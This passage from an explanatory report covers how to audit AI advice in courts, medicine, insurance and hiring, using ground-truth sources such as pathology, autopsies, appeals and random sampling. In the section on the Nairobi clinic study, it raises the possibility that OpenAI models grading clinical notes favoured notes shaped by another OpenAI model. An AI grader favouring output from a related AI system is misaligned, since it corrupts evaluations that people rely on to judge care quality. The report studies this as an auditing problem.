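Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about such errors. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor.

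The total has tripled in under ten months, but lawyers' error rate may not have. More people may be using AI in court, and judges and opponents may have started checking more citations. Charlotin counts only cases in which a court issued a decision about the problem, and his description of the database, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, makes clear that the full number of fake citations must be larger. The database omits invented cases that nobody looked up. The lawyers who get caught are also not typical of the profession. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that they overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms. Large firms may check their work better, or they may correct mistakes before a judge rules on them.

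Finding that a cited case does not exist proves that the citation is false, but not that AI produced it. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer could not explain them and denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court did not determine where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out that a commercial incident tracker still listed the case as an AI failure. To measure AI errors, an auditor needs the lawyer's chat logs or search history as well as the false citation.

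Misreadings of real cases are harder to catch, because checking that the case exists doesn't reveal them. Somebody has to read the decision and compare it with what the brief claims, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a decision means. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer whose brief contained invented quotations from real decisions. When this came to light, he only deleted the quotation marks, so the corrected brief still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

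Charlotin codes fabricated cases and misrepresented ones separately. In a British immigration case from November 2025, he recorded one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. Judges may often read a brief closely only after finding an invented case in it. If so, the database will contain few briefs that only misrepresent real cases. Specialised research tools still hallucinate, even though they retrieve real documents before they write an answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put their hallucination rate at 17% to 33%, though those figures describe earlier versions of the tools.

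A random check would be unusually easy here, because the law reports can be used to check filings that nobody has challenged as well as those that caused a scandal. A court could draw 300 filings at random, look up every citation by computer, and have lawyers compare a random selection of the cited decisions with what the filings say about them. It should sample whole filings rather than single citations, because one careless brief may contain a dozen invented citations. This would give an error rate for filings, but it would not show how many rulings were wrong, because a lawyer can cite an invented case for a correct statement of the law.

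### Risk scores and re-arrest

Judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and parole boards deciding whether to release a prisoner, may see a score for the person's risk of committing a new offence. Auditors usually check the score by seeing whether police arrest the person again within a set period, typically two years, so they wait at least that long for an answer.

In 2016 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published the best-known audit of this kind. Through a public records request, it obtained the scores that COMPAS, a commercial tool, had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and then searched for new charges against them. The tool was wrong about 39% of the time for both Black and white people, which its developer cited as evidence that it was fair. Most of the errors about Black people, however, were false positives, while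 most of those about white people were false negatives, as *A Computational Decision-Tree Approach to Inform Post-Conviction Intake Decisions* (Kostyszyn, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2023) recounts. Among people with no new arrest in two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

ProPublica could count new arrests but not new offences, and this can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose 400 people re-offend in each of two groups of 1,000. In each group, a tool flags 280 of the re-offenders and 120 of the other 600 people, so its true false positive rate is 20%. If police catch 75% of the re-offenders in the first group and 40% in the second, an auditor who relies on re-arrests will calculate false positive rates of 27% and 34%, because uncaught re-offenders whom the tool flagged are counted as false positives.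 The tool treats both groups identically but appears harsher on the group that police watch less. By the same reasoning, heavy policing of one group can hide false positives in that group.

The audit also could not show what jailed people would have done if a court had released them, a gap that also affected the New York bail study. For parole, the unchecked cases are the prisoners the board refused to release. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests, so it could not tell whether a score had led any judge to jail or release someone.

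The economist Matias Barenstein later found a further problem with the follow-up period. ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two full years, unless they had a new arrest. This inflated the two-year re-arrest rate from about 36% to 45%. The error barely changed the false positive rates, since they depend only on people without a new arrest. An auditor can avoid this mistake by setting the last eligible decision date before looking at any outcomes.

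### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to detect benefit fraud. It followed fixed rules and compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant questions, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software could determine by itself that they had committed fraud. The agency then demanded the money back plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds.

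One of its rules spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The software would record her as earning $500 every week, including the weeks in which she truthfully reported earning nothing.

After lawsuits and complaints, the agency re-examined about 22,000 findings that the software had made without human involvement and reversed about 93% of them. This high figure is more believable because an agency reviewing its own work has an incentive to find few errors.

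Unlike the count of facial recognition arrests, this review had a list of every automated finding in the period, whether or not the person had objected. Appeals would have been a poor substitute because claimants had 30 days to appeal, and many first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund, long after the deadline.

The 93% may include people who made an honest mistake and received too much money. Fraud requires intent, so the agency could reverse a fraud finding against them even if they still owed a repayment. An auditor should therefore record separately whether there was an overpayment and whether there was fraud. The review also covered only people whom the software had accused, so it didn't measure how much fraud the software missed.

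### What an appeal can settle

Appeal judges rule mostly on the law, as they did in the DNA exonerees' cases. They usually defer to the lower court's findings of fact and seldom hear new evidence, so when they overturn a decision that relied on AI advice, the reversal does not prove that the advice was wrong.

Arteaga won his appeal in June 2023, when a New Jersey appeals panel ruled that he was entitled to information about the facial recognition search because no court in the state had found the software reliable. The panel did not have to decide whether he was the robber. New York police then refused to hand over the information, prosecutors reduced the charges, and he pleaded guilty. An auditor therefore can't tell from his successful appeal whether the software made an error.

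A failed appeal is also poor evidence that the advice was sound. In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for a statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but it dismissed the offender's challenge to his four-year sentence (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026). A count of reversals would miss this case. American appeal courts can likewise uphold a conviction after finding that the trial judge wrongly admitted a piece of evidence, if they think the other evidence was enough.

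Appeals also miss most of the errors that other evidence has exposed. In all eight wrongful arrests that the Post examined, the charges were dismissed, so there was no conviction to appeal. People who plead guilty usually give up most of their grounds for appeal. American prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, so a mistake in a guilty defendant's favour almost never reaches a higher court.

Reversals can still help an auditor who reads the reasons for them. Suppose 30 of 200 appeals against AI-influenced decisions succeed. In 24 of them, the defence didn't receive documents or the court broke a rule. In the other six, new evidence showed that the original decision was factually wrong. All 30 are errors by the rule, but only the six are known errors in fact. The auditor should record the 24 as factually indeterminate, and can then look for an alibi, a payroll record or a physical trace that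 might settle them.

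## Checking AI advice in medicine

Hospitals establish ground truth more often than courts do, because treatment frequently depends on it. A surgeon who removes a lump sends it to a pathologist, who examines the tissue under a microscope. Many countries also keep a registry of people with cancer. An auditor can compare AI advice with these records without ordering new tests. The table lists them alongside three other sources of ground truth.

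| Truth source | Delay | Coverage | Its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | Days | Patients whom a doctor thought worth a biopsy | Few for obvious cancers, more for borderline changes |
| Disease registry | Often two years or more | Most people in the registry's area | Misses people who move away and disease that nobody has diagnosed |
| Autopsy | A day or two after death | A small share of people who die | Finds no cause in under 5% of adult deaths |
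| Blinded chart review | Minutes or hours per case | Any patient with adequate notes | Many, since reviewers often disagree |
| Successful appeal against an insurer | Weeks or months | Refusals that somebody contested | Unknown, since few rulings get a further check |

The autopsy figure comes from *The Persistent Value of the Autopsy* (Shojania and Burton, 2004). The error rates of pathology and registries vary with the disease and with how well the registry tracks people. Even a biopsy can mislead, for example if the needle misses the tumour. *Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004) cites a study in which autopsies often contradicted the cancer diagnoses of patients who had a biopsy while alive.

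### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every year or two. Nearly all get the all-clear. Doctors have no reason to biopsy these women, so nobody knows at the time which cancers the radiologists missed.

Some missed cancers later appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Suppose a woman has a clear mammogram in March and finds a lump the following January. A biopsy confirms cancer, the hospital reports it to the cancer registry, and an auditor matches the registry entry to her March mammogram. Because the registry also covers women who had no biopsy after screening, counting interval cancers removes much of the verification bias that comes from checking only flagged scans.

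An interval cancer is only a possible miss, though. The tumour may have been too small to see in March, or dense breast tissue may have hidden it. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening scans of 46 interval cancers. They classed eight (17%) as missed by the original readers and 19 (41%) as true negatives, with no visible sign of cancer. The other 19 had faint signs. The reviewers knew that every scan belonged to a woman with cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see, so the 17% may be too high. An auditor can reduce this problem by mixing in scans from healthy women and not telling the reviewers which are which.

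The researchers also ran AI software on the 46 scans. It marked the site of the cancer in 16 and the wrong place in 11. An audit that looked only at the software's risk score could count some of those 11 as successes, even though the marks would have drawn a radiologist's attention to healthy tissue.

Interval cancers also reveal only the missed tumours that grow quickly. If a missed tumour causes no symptoms before the next screening, radiologists may find it then, and it will count as a success for that screening instead of a failure of the first.

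### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers used interval cancers to test AI in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022 they randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, and analysed 105,915 of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

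In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. The trial therefore tested the whole workflow, in which AI replaced most second readings, rather than the software alone.

The trial had a non-inferiority design, meaning that the researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than usual screening. They set a margin of 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass only if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the control group's. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening therefore narrowly passed, but the same interval means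 that the trial did not show a reduction in interval cancers. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the difference was 0.21 per 1,000, or about one woman in 4,800, and the true rate could plausibly be higher with AI.

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not add false alarms. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance would not easily explain. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's programme, which also used two readers, detected about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, so the control group's sensitivity was not unusually low.

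The trial defined a missed cancer as an interval cancer, so the sensitivity figures need careful reading. The next table shows the counts behind those figures, derived from the published rates.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5% | 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Unless chance explains the difference, this suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next appointment. Some were probably dangerous tumours that the radiologists caught one screening round early. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis, in which a woman has unnecessary surgery or other treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed her.

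Sensitivity rises in either case. Suppose that all 76 extra cancers were harmless and that the AI group had 93 interval cancers, like the control group. Sensitivity would still have risen to 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%, even though the extra detections helped no one.

Some evidence supports a less bleak reading. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, treats this as a sign of real benefit. Gommers and colleagues found no gain in sensitivity for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are a common source of overdiagnosis. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48), though the researchers present these counts only as descriptive results.

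Small invasive tumours can be harmless too, so it would take more follow-up to tell whether AI led to overdiagnosis. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, later screenings should bring the number of cancers diagnosed in the control group up to the number in the AI group. A lasting difference would suggest overdiagnosis. We also can't tell from interval cancers whether fewer women will die, or whether radiologists get worse at reading scans on their own after years of using the software.

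*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rates were also higher with AI in other countries. The rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings in Denmark, and a German study found a rate of 6.7 with AI compared with 5.7 without it. Detection rates alone can't show whether the additional tumours were dangerous or harmless.

The wait for interval cancer results is also long enough for developers to update their software. More than three years passed between the last MASAI screening and the published results. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval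 cancers. A hospital that tested the update only on cancers its radiologists had found would have seen an improvement that did not extend to the ones they missed.

### What autopsies reveal about selection

An autopsy can find a disease that no doctor suspected. Shojania describes a 45-year-old man whom an emergency doctor sent home with painkillers for a suspected kidney stone. His mother found him dead the next morning, and the autopsy revealed a perforated stomach ulcer.

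Shojania, Burton and their colleagues reviewed 53 series of autopsies from 1959 to 1999. The median rate of major errors, in which doctors had missed the main disease or the primary cause of death, was 23.5% across the series, with a range from 4.1% to 49.8%. In a median of 9.0% of autopsies, the patient might have lived to leave hospital if doctors had made the right diagnosis in time.

Doctors often dismiss such figures, arguing that they request autopsies mainly in puzzling cases. The researchers tested this by modelling how the error rate changed with the share of deaths autopsied. For an American hospital in 2000, the model estimated a major error rate of 24.4% if the hospital autopsied 5% of deaths, and 8.4% if it autopsied all of them. The 8.4% is an extrapolation, since hospitals do not autopsy everyone who dies.

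So the doctors are partly right, and applying the 24.4% to all deaths would overstate the error rate almost threefold. But selective checking can still miss most errors. Among 1,000 deaths, an 8.4% rate means 84 major errors. If the hospital performs 50 autopsies and finds errors in 24.4% of them, it discovers about 12, compared with about four if it had chosen the patients at random. The other 72 errors, about 85% of the total, are among the 950 patients without an autopsy, a rate of 7.6%. Shojania also cites prospective studies in which doctors had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would produce a surprise.

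Autopsies have become too rare to serve as a general check. Shojania reports that fewer than 6% of American deaths outside the forensic system led to an autopsy in 1994, the last year with national figures when he wrote. The rate had been 40% to 50% a generation earlier. In a later survey of one state, more than half of the hospitals had performed no autopsies in a year. These figures are old, so a hospital planning an audit needs its own current rate. It could also ask families for permission to perform autopsies in a random sample of deaths, although families who agree may differ from those who refuse.

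An auditor can compare AI advice with autopsy findings, but the comparison has limits. Autopsy studies count a missed diagnosis as an error even if no competent doctor could have recognised the disease, so an error doesn't necessarily mean the diagnosis was unreasonable given the evidence available. They also count a diagnosis as correct if doctors reached it at any time before death, so software that named the disease a week too late would be counted as correct. And because autopsies cover only people who died, they can't be used to find wrong advice that patients survived.

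### Reviewing the notes in Nairobi

Most patients in primary care never have a biopsy or an autopsy, so researchers often ask doctors to judge the clinical notes instead. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, did this for AI Consult, a tool that runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background of a visit. The tool checks what the clinician has typed and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal but can then ignore it.

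*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics that had randomly given about half of their clinicians an AI decision-support tool. The researchers had 108 doctors grade the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing that an AI tool existed. In the main study period, visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

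The reviewers often disagreed. Two of them graded 1,387 of the visits, and their kappa values for whether an error had occurred were between 0.22 and 0.29. The published figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. At these kappa values and error rates, when one reviewer found a diagnostic error, a second would have found one only about half the time. This kind of disagreement affects both groups, so it is more likely to obscure a difference between them than to create one. That makes the 16% reduction more credible than the 35% error rate.

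A more serious problem is that reviewers saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write better notes. For example, a red signal for missing vital signs gets clinicians to record them. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. Hiding which group a visit came from does not help if the tool has changed the evidence that reviewers use. Staff also phoned patients eight days later, and fewer than 40% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance.

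Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the notes. The models agreed with the doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other, but the models' grades showed a larger reduction in treatment errors from the tool (19% and 22%) than the doctors' grades did (13%). The models may have graded more consistently, but they may also have favoured notes that another OpenAI model had helped to shape, and their agreement with the doctors can't rule that out.

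The reviews allowed a check on the tool's own signals. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last signal about the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow, and 21% where it was green. The signals were therefore informative, but errors were still common after a green one, at least by the reviewers' standard.

A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026), followed patients more closely. It randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and reached almost all of them. Two doctors then judged each reported event without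 knowing which group it came from.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could not rule out a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

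Meanwhile, reviewers who graded 2,000 sets of notes again preferred those from the AI group. The odds of a higher rating were 74% greater for the diagnosis and 71% greater for the treatment plan. But the trial found no clear improvement in correct antibiotic use, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. One explanation is that care improved, but most patients in primary care recover anyway. Another is that the notes improved more than the care. An auditor with only the chart reviews would not have seen the discrepancy between the reviewers' ratings and the trial's other results.

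### Refusals that insurers reverse

American insurers often require doctors to get approval before providing costly care, and some now use AI to review the requests. Successful appeals against refusals appear to identify errors in those reviews. The best data cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare.

Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a success rate of 67% for 2025, but it covers only the six largest insurers and non-urgent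 requests, so the drop may not be real. The rule behind the 2025 figures requires insurers to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed, but not the number of appeals.

Because so few people appeal, neither percentage is the error rate for all refusals. The share of all refusals that insurers reversed, about 9% in 2024, is not that error rate either.

A random sample of refusals gives a better estimate of the error rate than appeals do. The inspector general of the US health department randomly sampled 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and had coding experts and doctors examine the files. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) estimates that 13% of the refusals were for requests that met Medicare's rules. An earlier review by the same office found that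 insurers overturned about 75% of the refusals that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The periods differ, but the gap is far too wide for appealed refusals to be typical of all refusals.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. The doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. In some of the cases that the inspector general examined, however, the insurer had asked for more documents when the file already contained enough. The insurer also hears the first appeal. If it upholds its refusal in a Medicare Advantage plan, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage the insurer to concede early. The success rate of appeals in 2024 ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, but the data don't show whether Centene made more mistakes or conceded more readily.

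The larger problem for an audit of AI is that these figures don't separate refusals that followed AI advice from the rest. They also don't give the type of care or the reason for refusal. KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* points out that nobody can tell from them whether a refusal was appropriate. An auditor would need to know what the software recommended in each case, and then to draw a random sample, as the inspector general did. The sample should include approvals, because patients don't appeal when an insurer approves care they didn't need.

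### Why published cases are not an audit

Medical journals publish cases with confirmed diagnoses, which are convenient for testing AI. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis, on simulated versions of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system and a group of doctors worked through the cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

Success on such cases shows that a system can solve difficult problems, but not how often its advice is wrong in a particular clinic, because the cases are selected. Journals publish cases that are instructive and have an established answer. They seldom include patients whose symptoms clear up without a diagnosis, although such patients are common at clinics like Penda's.

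Testing an AI system only on published cases is most misleading about false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and two of them have a brain tumour. An AI system recommends a scan for both, and for 200 of the others. If a journal later published the two tumour cases and the system was tested on those, it would score 100%, because the test would leave out the 200 unnecessary scans.

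A published case is tidier than a real visit because someone who already knew the answer chose which details to include. In a real visit, the clinician has to decide what to ask and may record only part of what the patient says. Testing an AI system alone on such cases also leaves out the doctor, who may reject its advice. A hospital can use these tests to choose which system to try, but to audit the system afterwards, the hospital has to follow up its own patients, including those who seemed to have nothing wrong.

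### Forecasts that nobody can test

For some patients, an auditor can never learn whether a prognosis was right, however long the auditor waits. For example, when doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, the auditor can't find out whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

Shen and colleagues studied 2,497 patients at one centre who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. Nobody can know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because doctors withdrew or limited treatment or because another fatal event, such as organ failure, came first. Of the remaining 1,068 patients, 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. An auditor who counts every unknown case as a failure to recover will calculate a recovery rate of 29%, while one who leaves those cases out will get 68%. Without any assumption about the unknown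 cases, the share of patients who would have recovered with continued treatment could be anywhere from 29% to 86%, although the top of that range is unrealistic.

How the auditor handles these cases also determines which software looks accurate. If the auditor counts every withdrawal of treatment as a failure to recover, a tool can score well by predicting when doctors will stop treatment.

Leaving out patients with unknown outcomes hides large disagreements between models and experts. Shen and colleagues trained one model only on patients with known outcomes and another to also match experts' estimates for the rest. The two models ranked the patients with known outcomes equally well, with discrimination scores of 0.88. For patients with unknown outcomes, the first model's forecasts differed from the experts' average estimate by an average of 41 percentage points, and the second's by five.

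The second model gained this agreement but lost accuracy on patients with known outcomes. Its Brier score for them was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first model and 0.25 for always predicting 50% (lower is better). The first model could still be wrong about the other 1,429 patients. Two-thirds of the patients it learned from had recovered, so it may be far too optimistic about patients whose doctors saw little chance of recovery. The experts, however, may share the pessimism that led those doctors to stop treatment.

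Doctors and hospitals differ in when they withdraw treatment, so an auditor could check how similar patients fare where treatment continues for longer, much as researchers compare lenient and strict judges. This might show that forecasts of no recovery are too pessimistic on average. The comparison would not cover patients from whom every hospital withdraws treatment, and a forecast that they won't recover can keep looking correct as long as doctors act on it.

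## Checking AI advice in hiring

Hiring has weaker ground truth than law or medicine. Employers seldom learn what happened to the applicants they rejected, and they can judge the people they hired only by opinions and work records, since there is no equivalent of a biopsy for job performance.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company interviewed 5.4% of the applicants and hired 0.6%, or roughly 500 people. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small subset of those hired.

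### What an employer can observe

An auditor who wants to know whether the AI picked good workers has four main truth sources.

| Truth source | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's rating | One person's opinion of the employee's work | The manager may have chosen the employee, seen the AI's score or favoured one group |
| Output, such as sales or calls handled | The part of the job that somebody counts | It also depends on the employee's territory, shift and colleagues |
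| Retention | How long the employee stays | Excellent employees may leave for better jobs, and weak ones may stay |
| Later career elsewhere | Jobs and promotions at other companies | Success in a different job may say little about this one |

Ratings are most misleading when the managers and the AI share a bias. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, models an employer that gives one group less credit for the same success. An algorithm trained on that employer's records can still reduce hiring bias if the employer undervalues the group's successes only up to a point. Beyond that point, the algorithm can only entrench the bias, however varied the past hiring decisions were.

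Later careers are the only evidence about whether rejected applicants would have been good hires. An auditor could look up a random sample of these applicants on professional networking sites after three years, though people who keep their profiles up to date may not be typical. Rejections by other companies are weak evidence that the first rejection was right, since those companies may use the same software, which could have repeated its mistake.

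Some errors in hiring advice are much easier to check than others. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a typical system. Software extracts facts from each résumé, converts them into numbers, scores them against the job description and ranks the applicants, and a person makes the final decision. Extraction is difficult because résumés vary in layout and wording, but the original résumé is an excellent source of truth for checking it, and it exists for rejected applicants too. If the software overlooked a nursing licence that the applicant had listed, its advice was based on a factual error, whether or not that applicant would have been the best nurse.

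### Why a useful score can look useless

Employers often judge a hiring score by its correlation with later performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This figure is usually too low because employers measure performance only for the people they hire, a problem called range restriction. A company that hires only high scorers employs people with nearly the same scores, so most differences in their performance come from other causes.

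The standard correction uses the correlation among the people hired (r) and the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired (U), with spread measured as the standard deviation:

Corrected correlation = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

If the observed correlation is 0.20 and the hired applicants' scores have 60% of the full spread, U is 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. The top of the fraction is then 0.333 and the bottom is 1.035, so the corrected correlation is 0.32.

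The correction makes a modest score look somewhat better. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means an applicant in the top half of the scores has a 56% chance of being in the top half for performance. At the corrected value of 0.32, the chance is 60%.

The result depends heavily on the spread, as the next table shows for the same observed correlation of 0.20.

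| Spread among those hired, as a share of the full spread | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.45 |

An auditor who assumes 60% when the truth is 90% will therefore report a correlation that is almost 50% too high. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that psychologists made this kind of mistake for decades. When psychologists pooled many studies, they took the amount of restriction from the few that reported it and applied it to the rest. But many of the rest had tested existing employees who had not been hired using the test, so their scores were probably not much restricted. Without the excessive correction, the estimated correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Sackett and colleagues advise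 against correcting at all without a sound estimate of the restriction.

The AI software scores everyone who applies, so an employer can measure the restriction directly if it keeps the scores of the people it rejected.

The formula also assumes that the score has the same straight-line relationship with performance across its whole range, and that the employer chose people by that score. Recruiters often break the second assumption. For example, they may hire low scorers only if they have outstanding references, and those hires could perform as well as the high scorers. The correlation among employees would then be close to zero and would stay there after the correction, even if the score predicts performance well across all applicants.

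### Experiments that reach rejected applicants

A few studies have found ways to learn about people whom the usual process would have turned away.

Li and colleagues did this with past records. The company's recruiters chose whom to interview from the online application alone. The researchers trained one model to pick the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. They built a second model that also favoured applicants whose prospects were uncertain, because interviewing them would provide data on unfamiliar kinds of applicants. They then used inverse probability weighting to estimate what share of each model's picks would have been hired, including those the company never interviewed. About 10% of the recruiters' picks were hired, compared with an estimated 32% for the first model and 27% for the second.

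Weighting is fairly trustworthy here because the recruiters had seen little that the researchers hadn't. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, so Li and colleagues could also use the leniency method to check for hidden information. Applicants who got past strict screeners did no better in the interviews than those who got past lenient ones, so the screeners don't seem to have spotted talent that the data missed.

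The study's weaker point is its use of hiring as ground truth, since "hired" means that the company's interviewers liked the applicant and the applicant accepted the job. A model that predicts this well may simply reproduce the interviewers' tastes. In the small group of hires with later records, the models' scores were more closely related to performance ratings and promotions than the recruiters' preferences were, but Li and colleagues call this evidence noisy.

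Cowgill ran a live experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer. Among applicants with more than a 10% predicted chance of an offer, a random draw selected who would get an interview regardless of the human screener's opinion. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment, so the algorithm's prediction could not influence the interviewers' verdicts.

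This produced outcome data on applicants whom the algorithm chose but the screeners would have rejected. They were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than applicants whom both had chosen, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, enough to move an average employee to between the 58th and 66th percentile. Many had unusual backgrounds, such as a degree from a less prestigious college or no previous job in the field. The algorithm could learn about such people because the screeners were inconsistent and had let some of them through.

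The experiment did not cover applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners rejected, so it could not show whether both had overlooked the same good engineers.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studies managers who overrule an algorithm's hiring advice. At different times, fifteen companies introduced an online job test for low-skilled service work, and an algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red rating. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Managers could still choose a yellow applicant over a green one, and those who did so more often ended up with employees who left sooner.

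Those managers might have been accepting lower retention to get some other quality, or might have had worse applicants to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared the yellow applicants whom managers had preferred with green applicants from the same pool whom managers had passed over but hired later. The green applicants still stayed longer. An employer's own files rarely contain outcomes for people it first turned down, but an auditor can look for similar cases wherever applicants can reapply. Because the comparison measures only retention, it can't show whether the yellow applicants did better work while they stayed.

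In Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the AI conducted the interview instead of recommending whom to hire. A recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and made the hiring decisions. With AI interviews, 12% more applicants received an offer, 18% more started work, and 17% more were still in the job after 30 days.

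The last two figures are almost equal, so people who started work after an AI interview were about as likely to stay a month as those who started after a human one. The firm hired more people with no visible loss of quality by this measure, but thirty days is too short to show much about how well they did the job.

### Testing for unequal treatment

Advice that picks good workers can still treat groups differently. Both of Li and colleagues' models chose applicants who were far more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. But Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the recruiters interviewed, 4.2% of the first model's choices and 24.3% of the second's. An audit of hiring success alone would have rated the two models about equally.

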